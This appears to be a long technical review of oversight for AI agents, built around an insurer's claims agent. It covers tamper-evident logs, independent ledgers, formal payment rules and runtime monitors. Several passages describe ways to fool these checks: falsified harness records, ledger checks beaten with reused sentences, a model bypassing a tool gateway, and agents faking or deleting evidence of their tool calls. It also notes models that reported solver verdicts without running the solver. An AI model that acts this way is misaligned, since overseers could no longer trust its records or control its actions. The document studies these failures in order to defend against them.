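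The advantage of a blockchain over other anchors is that two parties in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. An insurer can avoid the expense of a blockchain by naming a timestamping service in its contracts. For purely internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. Publishing a 32-byte root doesn't preserve the log. If the insurer loses or withholds the entries, the root establishes only that some log existed. Brömme adds that the order of entries on a blockchain may reflect fees and network delays instead of the order of events, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.

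### Why a valid seal can cover a false record

Chains, signatures and anchors protect integrity by establishing that entries haven't changed since someone sealed them. They don't establish that the entries were true or that none are missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal. Sequence numbers don't help with events that the harness never logged, because those events never received a number. Such omissions can be unintentional. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) asks whether a ledger stays complete under real load, since a logger that drops entries when busy would still produce a valid chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that sealing a party's own entries can't establish that it did nothing else.

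Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for programming, and quote the lines behind each verdict. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the software computed itself, and the other thirteen had neither protection. Neither this model nor a second one from another vendor found a framework whose record an outsider could check. The audit did not cover closed products such as Claude Code.

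The researchers then gave aider, a programming agent, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a statement, which the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because aider hashed exactly what it had written. Adding a hash chain to a harness therefore doesn't prevent the harness from writing a false record, or reveal that it has done so.

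### Gaps that nobody planted

SWE-agent, another programming agent, omitted tool calls from its saved records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. When GPT-5.5 sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Over 28 runs, the saved records lacked 37 of 412 tool calls, and 19 runs had at least one gap. Of the missing calls, 21 were parallel calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained.

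SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so the gaps mostly hide attempts that changed nothing. Those attempts would still matter to an insurer. If the agent tried to pay the same claim twice and the harness refused the second call, such a record would omit the second attempt. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the study's 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Most harnesses kept fairly accurate records, but a reader cannot tell from a record alone whether it is one of the misleading ones.

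### What a careful reader notices

Perhaps a good reader could spot a false record without any second source. Dai and colleagues tested this with records from five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. They changed one item in each of 115 records by removing it, rewriting it or inventing a new one, and refined the changes until a strong model comparing the two versions side by side couldn't reliably pick out the altered one. Three models and twenty people then judged single records:

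| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly did best when scored by correct alarms minus false ones. But if one record in a hundred were altered, only about one in eleven of its warnings would be right. Clumsier alterations would be easier to notice, and newer models may do better. But a missing reply may leave no trace that even a perfect reader could find. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro suspected faithful records more often than incomplete ones.

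With the record, the same models named the fault in the program in 74 to 91 percent of runs, compared with at most 17 percent from the final code alone. They were much worse at judging their own evidence. When asked to identify which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, all three overstated the share of such quotations by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator can therefore get a correct and convincing explanation from a model that is wrong about how well the record supports it.

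### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer it runs on. Dai and colleagues used a *second writer*, a logger separate from the harness, to record each activity. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, while the sandbox around the harness logged every process it started and every file it changed. Both wrote their entries to a ledger that the harness didn't write to.

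A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as an invention or a rewrite. Each record format needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting a file into comparable pieces, plus exceptions for text that the harness is allowed to write itself.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
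|---|---|---|
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without later exceptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The held-out test gives a poor estimate of false alarms because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading its records. The 84 clean records are better evidence, since the researchers had fixed every rule before the runs began. The comparison reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent. The rules were also strict enough for the program to flag all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with ledgers from different tasks. The 52 in the last row depends on a later correction to a scoring program that couldn't read one database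 format.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run passed, because the program checked only whether the sentence occurred somewhere in the ledger. After a small repair that let each ledger entry account for only one piece of the record, all 50 attempts in a second round failed. The stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

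The ledger added little overhead. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The necessary data took up 1.08 times as much space as the records, although the prototype used 2.78 times as much because it stored duplicates.

### What the outside ledger cannot see

A log of model traffic contains only what passed between the harness and the model. Many runs end with a tool output that the harness never sends back to the model, so the proxy has no copy to compare. One of the two alterations missed in the 84 runs was in such an output, where the record showed a failed test as passed. The sandbox log contained the program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, but not the text of the output. The comparison also excludes prompts in the record, because no outside component logged who wrote them.

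A harness can also give the model the same false result that it writes in its record. The researchers built a harness that changed failed test results to passes before sending them to the model or recording them, so the model traffic agreed with the record. The exit codes revealed the false results in all 11 runs in which they occurred, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. In the insurer's system, a harness might report a successful transfer as failed, and the model would reasonably try to pay again. The harness logs and the model traffic would agree, and only the payment system's record would show that the first transfer had succeeded.

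The method assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model except through the proxy. In the early runs, the harness could have written to the ledger because it shared database access with the second writer. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each writer its own account and made the proxy the harness's only outside connection.

Whoever operates the ledger can still rewrite it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only 72 and 74 percent of calls. The whole study involved a single operator and programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the exact detection rates may not hold for insurance claims.

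### Where a second writer can stand

The insurer already has several systems that could keep an independent record:

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | The exact input and the model's reply | Actions that the harness takes without the model, and whether a reported tool result was true |
| Tool gateway | Each requested action, its arguments and the result | Calls that take another route, and the text that led to the request |
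| Mail server | Messages that arrived or left, with their times | Letters sent through another service, and what the agent made of a message |
| Payment system | Amount, recipient and time of each transfer | Attempts stopped earlier, and the reason for paying |

The gateways can monitor only what passes through them. Kodathala connected two agent programs to a tool gateway but left their built-in tools switched on. The model used the built-in tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Switching those tools off helps, as does making the gateway the only way out of the network. The strongest of Kodathala's measures is to keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway, so that a call by another route has no credentials to log in with.

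For the insurer, the payment system is probably the best place to start, because it records every transfer whatever the harness logs. Each night, a program can match every transfer with one payment entry in the harness's log and one passed check. A transfer without a check means that a payment bypassed the checker, even if the harness logged nothing. A payment entry without a transfer means that the log contains a payment that never happened. The program should match a transaction number as well as the amount, because otherwise it could match the transfer for one 3,800-euro claim with the log entry or check for another.

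A second writer also has to be out of the agent's reach. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Brömme cites the independent investigation, which documented agents trying to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts and, in a few demonstrations, successfully faking tool calls. Sending each entry to a separate machine as it happens protects earlier entries from a later break-in, provided the agent can't log in to that machine. If the insurer's own IT department runs the machine, its log still can't settle a dispute in which the customer accuses the insurer. Copies held by the bank, an outside mail provider or the model provider are better evidence in such a dispute.

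### Proof of which program kept the log

Hardware attestation can reduce how much outsiders must trust the operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't easily inspect or change. The processor measures the program loaded there and signs the result, which an outsider can compare with the measurement of a published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the tool gateway this way, though they haven't built it. The regulator could then confirm that the insurer was running the published gateway with logging switched on.

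The guarantee fails if an attacker steals the attestation key. It covers the program's identity but not its data, and it doesn't cover actions that bypass the protected program. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) make a similar point in *AI Identity* about certificates for running software, which establish that a trusted process is connected but not what it will do next.

### Deleting personal data while the chain stays valid

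A log designed to expose deletions conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. If the insurer erased a medical letter from a chained entry, every later check would report tampering. The insurer can avoid this by keeping the letter in a separate store and only its fingerprint in the entry. If the stored letter is encrypted, the insurer can delete it by destroying the key, and the chain stays valid.

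Kodathala's gateway deletes the encrypted content after the retention period but keeps the row with its hash and the decision. It also records the deletion as a new event in the chain. An auditor can still establish that the agent made a certain call on a certain day and that its details were later deleted.

How the software creates the keys determines what it can delete. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key for event i in batch t from a key for the whole batch:

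$$k_{t,i} = \text{HKDF}(K_t, \text{event}_i)$$

HKDF, a standard key-derivation function, derives each event's key from the batch key Kₜ, so the insurer can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the others. But destroying one event's key doesn't make that event unreadable while Kₜ exists, because anyone with Kₜ can compute the key again. Destroying Kₜ makes the whole batch unreadable unless the insurer first encrypts the other events under new keys. If each claim has an independent random key instead, the insurer can delete one customer's file by destroying its key, without affecting anyone else's.

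Destroying a key requires destroying every backup of it too. Someone can still guess short items, such as account numbers, from their hashes unless the software hashes each text together with a long random value and deletes that value along with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata still identifies the person. Destroying the insurer's key also doesn't delete the copies of the same letter that second writers, such as the mail server, the model gateway and the model provider, may hold.

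## Writing rules that a machine can check

Even a complete and unaltered record helps only after the insurer has paid. To prevent a wrong payment, the insurer needs rules that a program can test, and it has to get them from sentences written for people, such as this one from its claims manual: "Pay up to 5,000 euros if the loss is covered and no exclusion applies, unless the exclusion is itself waived."

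### From a sentence to a formula

A claims handler could follow that sentence, but a programmer has to ask what it means. If "up to 5,000 euros" limits the payment, a loss of 7,000 euros leads to a payment of 5,000. If it limits the loss, the agent must pass that claim to a person. "Covered" must mean that a clause such as 4.2 grants cover, because the words about exclusions would be redundant if it meant the final decision. "Waived" could refer to an exception in the policy or to a goodwill decision by an employee. The sentence also mentions only one exclusion, although two may apply to the same loss.

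Suppose the claims department decides that larger losses go to a person, that only an exception in the policy counts as a waiver, and that every exclusion that applies needs one. For a payment of a euros on a loss of ℓ euros, the rule becomes

$$\text{pay}(a) \Rightarrow 0 < a \le \ell \le 5000 \,\land\, \text{granted} \,\land\, \forall e\,\big(\text{applies}(e) \Rightarrow \text{waived}(e)\big)$$

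where e ranges over the exclusions in the policy. For clause 7.3, "applies" means that the leak was slow, and "waived" means

$$\text{hidden} \,\land\, (\text{date reported} - \text{date found} \le 14 \text{ days})$$

The loss on the kitchen floor is small enough, and clause 4.2 grants cover. But the leak was slow and the customer reported it after 28 days, so the program blocks the payment.

The formula forbids certain payments but doesn't require any. An agent that refused every valid claim would never break it, so the insurer needs a separate check for wrongful refusals.

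Each name in the formula stands for a data field, which needs a type and a supplier:

| Field | Type | Supplier | How the value arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Whole cents, above 0 | Payment call | Read directly |
| Loss | Whole cents, above 0 | Repair invoice | Read directly, if the invoice covers only this damage |
| Cover granted | Yes, no, unknown | Model or claims handler | Judgement |
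| Slow leak, hidden leak | Yes, no, unknown | Model or claims handler, from the plumber's report | Judgement |
| Date found | Date | Customer, on the claim form | Read directly, but only the customer knows whether it is true |
| Date reported | Date | Mail server | Read directly |

Types prevent some expensive mistakes. If the checker reads amounts in cents and the payment service reads them in euros, the checker approves a call for 380,000 as 3,800 euros, but the service pays out 380,000 euros. Allowing "unknown" as a value also helps, because a plain yes-or-no field forces whoever fills it in to guess when they don't know the answer. The insurer can then send every claim with an unknown value to a person.

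A program can compare amounts, subtract dates and combine the answers, but a model or a person must first judge whether months of dripping make a "slow leak" or whether a joint behind a wall was "hidden". The formula guarantees only that the payment is consistent with those judgements. Fields should therefore hold the most basic facts available. If they hold two dates, the program can count the days, whereas a field called "reported in time" would leave the counting to the model.

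The insurer should test the formula on cases with known answers, especially edge cases, before relying on it. Useful edge cases are losses of 5,000.00 and 5,000.01 euros, reports on day 14 and day 15, a missing date, and a loss that meets two exclusions but only one exception.

### Forms of constraint

The same rule can take several forms, which differ in what a successful check establishes:

| Form | Example | What a check establishes |
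|---|---|---|
| Schema or type | A loss is a positive whole number of cents | The data have the right form |
| Policy language | The agent may pay a claim unless an exclusion forbids it | The rules allow this request |
| Precondition and postcondition | Before: the claim is unpaid. After: the balance has fallen by the approved amount | One action started and ended in an acceptable state |
| Formula for a solver | No claim with a loss above 5,000 euros can pass | A property holds for every possible claim |
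| Proof for a small kernel | The checking program never approves more than 5,000 euros | A theorem follows from its stated assumptions |

Policy languages are designed for decisions about who may do what. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services released as open source, has rules that permit or forbid a request, with conditions after "when" and exceptions after "unless". A schema lists the users, actions, resources and fields that rules may mention. *AutoCedar*, a system for writing such rules, comes from Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), who explain that Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" matches and no "forbid" does. The insurer's rule for clause 7.3 could read:

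```
permit (principal == Agent::"claims", action == Action::"pay", resource is Claim)
when { context.payment > 0 && context.payment <= resource.loss
       && resource.loss <= 500000 && resource.coverGranted };

forbid (principal == Agent::"claims", action == Action::"pay", resource is Claim)
when { resource.slowLeak }
unless { resource.hiddenLeak && resource.daysToReport <= 14 };
```

The exception has to go inside the "forbid". A separate "permit" for hidden leaks would have no effect, because in Cedar a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit".

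A precondition determines whether a single step may start, and a postcondition applies to its result. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) uses both with a language model that writes program code, where a "guard" checks the result. If the guard rejects it, the workflow stays at the same step and the model tries again with the error message, up to a fixed number of times. In tests on three programming tasks, this raised the success rates of suitable small models by up to 66 percentage points and took 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation. Retrying works for code that nobody has used yet, but a check that fails after a bank transfer comes too late, so the insurer should check as much as it can in the precondition.

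An SMT solver searches for values that make a formula true. To compare two versions of a rule, a program can use the solver to search for a claim that they treat differently. If none exists, the versions are equivalent. If a new version requires a report in "fewer than 14 days" instead of "at most 14", the solver will return a claim reported at exactly 14 days. Tests at 10 and 28 days would miss this difference.

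A proof assistant such as Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. Any program, including a language model, may write the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. People need to trust only the kernel and the proof's stated assumptions. Writing a proof makes more sense for statements about all inputs, since an ordinary program can do a single check, such as comparing 3,800 with 5,000, just as well. Rules about the order of events, such as never paying a claim twice, also need a monitor that remembers earlier actions.

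### Models and a solver on chained exceptions

Insurance rules often form chains in which an exclusion removes cover, an exception restores it and a further condition cancels the exception. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested how well language models follow such chains. All three work for Aethis, a company that develops an alternative in which a language model drafts rules from a legal text and an SMT solver applies them to each case.

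One of their texts is an invented law on spacecraft crews. It requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A), unless the applicant is at least 60 (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (D). The applicant therefore meets this requirement if

$$(B \land \neg C) \lor D \lor A$$

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through D, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs.

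The benchmark has 225 scenarios: 99 on two requirements for British citizenship, 68 on spacecraft crews and 58 on construction insurance. Each model received the full text and the facts as typed fields, and the majority of three answers counted. In March 2026, the frontier models made no mistakes on the citizenship scenarios that they attempted. Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right, but only 56 of the 58 on insurance. Opus gave no correct answer in 70 further runs on its seven failures. A prompt instructing it to examine each exemption separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals.

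Most of these failures had disappeared by April, under the same model names. Opus 4.6 then got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, and GPT-5.4 got all 74 in an enlarged insurance set. Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance cases, and four model configurations scored between 18 and 20 on them. They also withdrew an earlier finding about reasoning effort that they couldn't reproduce. Newer models have since appeared, so these scores are weak evidence that today's best models misread exceptions. The change between March and April is a better reason to use a solver. An insurer that tested a hosted model in March would have been using a different one in April without knowing it, whereas a stored rule gives the same answers until someone edits it.

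The solver got all 225 scenarios right because the rules it ran also defined the correct answers. People wrote those rules, so the result is not evidence of how well models can draft them. The scenarios also gave the solver the difficult judgements as inputs. In the insurance set, 11 of the 14 fields are yes-or-no answers, including whether the defect caused the damage, which the parties to a real claim often dispute.

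LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks, provided a more realistic test. A model drafted rules for nine tasks, a model turned each case into typed fields, and the solver applied the rules. This combination got 900 of 949 cases right, against 871 for Sonnet 4.6 and 879 for Opus 4.7 working alone. GPT-5.4 did far worse, but largely because of the prompt. On one task, removing the worked examples raised its accuracy from 54 to 93 percent. The solver helped most where a rule combined several conditions. On the six tasks chosen at random, the combination's lead over the two Claude models was small enough that it could be due to chance.

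Simpson and colleagues call rule drafting the bottleneck. To catch errors, experts write test cases with expected outcomes, covering ordinary situations, borderline ones and chained exceptions. A draft must pass all of them before use. If it fails one, the software reports which condition was responsible and the model revises the draft. The company keeps the old cases and reruns them on every new version. The paper gives no figures for how many drafts contained errors or how many errors passed the tests, and no independent lawyer reviewed the generated rules. The 49 wrong answers on LegalBench include errors caused by bad rules and errors caused by bad field values, so they don't give an error rate for the rules alone.

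### Certificates for evidence, searches and actions

Koomullil goes further and attaches a certificate to each checked result. The certificate contains the data, the result and a proof that Lean can verify. The work is a preprint by one author at a company, Ascendr. Its pilots are small and cover certificates for evidence, searches and actions.

The evidence certificate starts by splitting an answer into separate statements. For each statement, a model scores how strongly the retrieved text supports it and how strongly the text contradicts it. Two thresholds turn the scores into one of four values:

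| | Weak contradiction | Strong contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong support** | Supported | Both |
| **Weak support** | Neither | Contradicted |

An emission gate then decides whether the system may send the answer. Each statement has a weight. If W⁺, W⁻ and W± are the shares of the total weight that belong to supported statements, contradicted ones and those with both values, the gate opens only when

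$$W^+ \ge \theta_e \quad \text{and} \quad W^- + W^\pm \le \theta_r$$

Suppose a refusal letter makes ten equally important statements, nine of which have clear support. The tenth says the leak was slow, which the plumber's report supports and a letter from the customer contradicts. A score that counted only support would be 100 percent. With θᵣ at 5 percent, the gate stops the letter because 10 percent of its content is in dispute.

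The system can send the largest part of an answer that passes and log the rest, instead of blocking the whole answer. This is risky for an insurer. If the software dropped the disputed statement about the slow leak but kept "clause 4.2 covers escaping water", the letter would read like a promise to pay. Koomullil's method can prevent this only if someone has declared that the two statements depend on each other.

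The pilot used HotpotQA. It compared 264 answers into which Koomullil had inserted a contradiction with 203 unaltered ones:

| Method | Contradictions caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Four-valued gate, θₑ = 0.50 | 100% | 6.4% |
| Four-valued gate, θₑ = 0.90 | 100% | 22.7% |
| Text similarity | 100% | 26.6% |
| Contradiction score alone | 97.7% | 4.4% |

The gate clearly beat text similarity, but a contradiction score without the four values did about as well. The test also made a perfect catch rate easier to reach, because contradictions that models tend to miss were less likely to be included. Three models, including GPT-5, first decided which of 300 altered answers really contained a contradiction, and GPT-5 then scored the statements for the gate. Koomullil discloses rewriting three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs.

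When the model scored each passage separately, the gate blocked 35.0 percent of the unaltered answers instead of 6.4 percent, because some statements need facts from several passages. For example, "The customer reported too late" needs clause 7.3, the discovery date from the claim form and the report date from the mail server. An insurer should therefore have the model score all three together.

The search certificate concerns rewording. For each text, a model wrote 25 versions with the same meaning and 15 with a different meaning. Let R_inv be the largest distance by which a harmless rewording moved the text's vector, and R_sig the smallest distance by which a change of meaning did. The useful premise is

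$$\Delta^2 = R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2 > 0$$

so that every harmless rewording stays closer to the original than any change of meaning. With two embedding models, this held for only 30 and 20 percent of 209 short questions, but for 100 and 98 percent of 64 long passages. Adding "not" to a short question changes one word, while a paraphrase may change nearly all of them.

Lean can still prove a bound on how much the similarity scores shift for the listed rewordings, whether or not the premise holds. But the bound did not predict which searches would change. Even for long passages, a rewording changed the top ten results in 63 to 73 percent of cases. Since an agent's own queries are usually short, the insurer gains more from fixed lookups by policy number than from this certificate.

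The action certificate belongs to the file-handling harness that blocked 67 percent of injected unsafe actions, short of its 95 percent target. The test had only 18 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 89 percent. Koomullil inserted them directly because GPT-5 had ignored nearly all the malicious instructions in a preliminary test. Of the six that got through, five were deletions within the permitted number, which arguably should not have counted as unsafe. The sixth moved a recent file, and the rule for moving files had no age condition. A programmer could find the missing condition in the log and add it. The harness blocked none of the six legitimate deletions and moves, but six is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms.

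### The judgements that a proof takes for granted

Lean checks only calculations on scores that a model produced from the plumber's report, so the proof is valid even if the model misread the report. Koomullil lists what each certificate depends on as named assumptions. The evidence certificate assumes that one model split the answer without omitting anything important and that another judged support and contradiction correctly. The search certificate assumes that the rewordings kept or changed the meaning as labelled. Other certificates depend on a model's confidence in its reasoning steps or on samples being independent.

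The action certificate looks stronger than it is because it needs no such named assumption. People still have to write its conditions and describe the system's state in Lean, and no proof can reveal a condition they left out, such as one on the file's age.

Naming the assumptions at least lets an auditor test them. Koomullil recommends comparing the support judgements with expert labels from the same field every month, and whenever the model or document collection changes. For the insurer, claims handlers would label statements from real claim files, since a good score on Wikipedia questions is little evidence that the system judges policy exclusions correctly. Checking a finished certificate usually takes less than a tenth of a second, but producing one requires many extra model calls. Koomullil gives a rough, unmeasured estimate that the most thorough configurations could cost 5 to 20 times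 as much as an ordinary answer.

### Errors in translation

The main objection to all these methods is that most of the difficulty lies in translating language into a formal rule, not in applying the rule. A solver or kernel will apply a mistranslated rule without detecting the error. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives two reasons why software can't simply check the translation: no mechanical test establishes that a sentence and a formula mean the same thing, and an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula.

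In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models translated legal text into solver code, and the best, Claude, made errors in about 25.5 percent of cases. These were mostly mismatched types and faulty syntax, which are easy to catch because the solver's software can reject them. Models also added assumptions that were not in the text, which can pass unnoticed. Some reported a solver verdict without running the code, and the real verdict was different. The insurer should therefore run the solver outside the model and log its output directly.

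The most dangerous errors produce valid rules. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a rule that a band's members may download its album. If the schema gives each user a role called "band member", the members of any band can download it. Later checks can't detect the mistake, because they use the same schema. The insurer would make a similar mistake if each claim had a single field called "exclusion waived", because waiving the slow-leak exclusion would also waive the exclusion for deliberate damage.

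Translating a formal rule back into ordinary language can expose some errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model turn a legal rule into a formula, describe the formula in words, and turn that description into a second formula. A solver then compared the two formulas. Among 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules, those that still failed the comparison after attempted repairs showed signs of altered meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as those that passed.

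Agreement between the formulas doesn't prove that either is right. Suppose the model misreads "within 14 days of finding the leak" as "within 14 days of the start of the leak". The description will repeat the misreading, the second formula will match the first, and the solver will report that they are equivalent. A person who compares the description with the original clause has a better chance of noticing the mistake.

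### Experts, reviewers, tests and versions

One reply to the objection is to have an expert define the concepts before a model writes any rules. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proposes that an expert write an ontology, a formal description of the things, processes and roles in a field. A model then turns the ontology into code and derives constraints from its policy rules and the preconditions of each process. The studies Sterling cites suggest that models are worse than experts at creating ontologies, though sometimes better than novices, and good at reasoning over existing ones. The main evidence that models can derive constraints from an ontology is Sterling's own experience. An expert would probably define waivers separately for each exclusion, but experts also make mistakes, and Sterling accepts that the system will enforce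 a badly specified constraint.

Review works better in small pieces. In AutoCedar, a person or a model first approves the schema, then reviews short conditions one at a time, each shown beside its source sentence. The software uses the approved conditions to compute floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. A model writes the final policy, and a solver checks it against both. For the insurer, a floor could include a payment for a 3,800-euro loss from a hidden leak that the customer reported after ten days. The check would then catch a rule that wrongly blocked valid payments, but not an agent that never proposed them.

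AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to an independently prepared reference in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 11 percent differed from the reference, so an insurer couldn't deploy the policies without reviewing them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two useful questions for reviewers: whether every requirement has a rule, and whether every rule has a requirement that justifies it. Its back-translator describes each rule without access to the original sentence, so it can't copy the intended meaning.

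Test cases help most when someone other than the drafter writes them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a generated policy as correct only if it compiles, passes a style check, and passes tests for requests it should allow and requests it should deny. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) describes software that generates such tests from the same extracted parts of a sentence as the policy. This saves work, but if the extraction replaces "finding" with "start", the policy and the tests will both use the wrong date. A claims handler who writes "found 2 March, reported 12 March, hidden leak: pay" before seeing the draft won't repeat that error.

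Even with these precautions, some wrong rules will get through, and each will give the wrong result for every claim it matches. A model that rereads the policy for each claim may get only some of them wrong, but the insurer can find and correct a faulty rule more easily than scattered misreadings. The insurer already stores the rule's version with each run, so it can list every claim that the faulty version handled and run the corrected rule on the same field values. It should also keep old versions, because a loss in March falls under the policy wording that applied in March, even if the insurer decides the claim in June.

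## Checking actions while the system runs

The formula for clause 7.3 can be checked using only the facts of one claim and one proposed payment, but a rule about the order of events, such as "never pay the same claim twice", needs a monitor. The monitor reads the events of a run one at a time and reports whether the rule holds, is broken or is still undecided. Checking the current run is far easier than proving that the agent could never break the rule.

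### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Engineers often write rules about order in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. LTL formulas describe infinite runs, whereas a monitor has only ever received a finite number of events. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, therefore added a third truth value, "inconclusive". After the events u, the verdict on a rule φ is

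$$[u \models \varphi] = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{false} & \text{if no continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi \\ \text{inconclusive} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The verdict on "never pay this claim twice" is inconclusive at the start, because two payments could still follow. It becomes false at the second payment and stays false. It can't become true as long as the agent is able to pay. By contrast, the verdict on "a person eventually reviews this claim" becomes true at the review and can never become false. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into a monitor that reaches its verdict as early as possible.

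The two examples belong to different classes. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, so every violation occurs at a definite event. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite run can violate it, because the good event may still come. A monitor can detect every violation of a safety property if it receives the relevant events. It can confirm some liveness properties, such as the review, but for others it never reaches a verdict. If new claims keep arriving, for example, it can neither confirm nor rule out that every claim eventually gets an answer, because an unanswered claim may still be answered and an answered one may be followed by another. Adding a deadline makes violations detectable. If every claim must get an answer within 30 days, a claim still unanswered on day 31 is a violation.

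### What a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider studied monitors that watch a run and halt it when the next action would break a rule. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they must decide from the events so far. If a run can break a rule without any single event being the violation, the monitor has no point at which to halt it. Halting also can't make an agent do something a rule requires, such as answer a customer.

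A monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can report on day 31 that no letter went out, but it can't stop the deadline from passing.

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can change the run as well as halt it. An *edit automaton* can suppress actions and insert new ones, which provably lets it enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. Suppose every payment must eventually have a decision letter. If the agent tries to pay before writing the letter, a monitor that can only halt the run can't determine whether the letter will follow. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent has written the letter and then release both, or it can send a standard letter itself. Holding an action back works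 only if the agent can continue without its result. If the letter has to quote the bank's transaction number, holding the payment causes a deadlock, because the agent can't finish the letter until the payment goes through.

### A payment monitor with three states

The insurer wants no payment before a coverage check on the same claim, and never two payments. For a claim c, the rule in LTL is

$$(\neg \text{pay}_c \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{check}_c) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}\,(\text{pay}_c \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{G}\,\neg \text{pay}_c)$$

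The first half forbids payment until a check has occurred, so if no check ever occurs, payment is never allowed. In the second half, **G** means "always" and **X** means "from the next event on", so a second payment is forbidden. "Check" means that a program has confirmed that the decision "covered" is on file.

A monitor for this rule needs to store one of three states for each claim:

| State of the claim | When a check arrives | When a payment request arrives |
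|---|---|---|
| New | Change to "checked" | Block |
| Checked | No change | Allow, change to "paid" |
| Paid | No change | Block |

Here is a run of five events on two claims, A and B:

| Event | Claim A afterwards | Claim B afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check on A | Checked | New | None needed |
| 2. Payment request for A | Paid | New | Allow |
| 3. Payment request for B | Paid | New | Block, no check |
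| 4. Check on B | Paid | Checked | None needed |
| 5. Payment request for A | Paid | Checked | Block, second payment |

If the monitor had only observed, its verdict would have become false for claim B at event 3 and for claim A at event 5. The monitor blocks both requests, so neither violation happens and the agent can still pay claim B.

The state machine is simple, but defining its events takes care. The monitor would allow two payments for one loss if the customer filed it under two claim numbers. It would also allow a payment of 4,900 euros after a check that approved 3,800, unless it stores the approved amount with the state "checked". The designer must also decide when a claim becomes "paid". If the monitor waits for the bank's confirmation, a second request can get through in the meantime. If it changes the state as soon as the request leaves, it will block a retry when the transfer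 fails.

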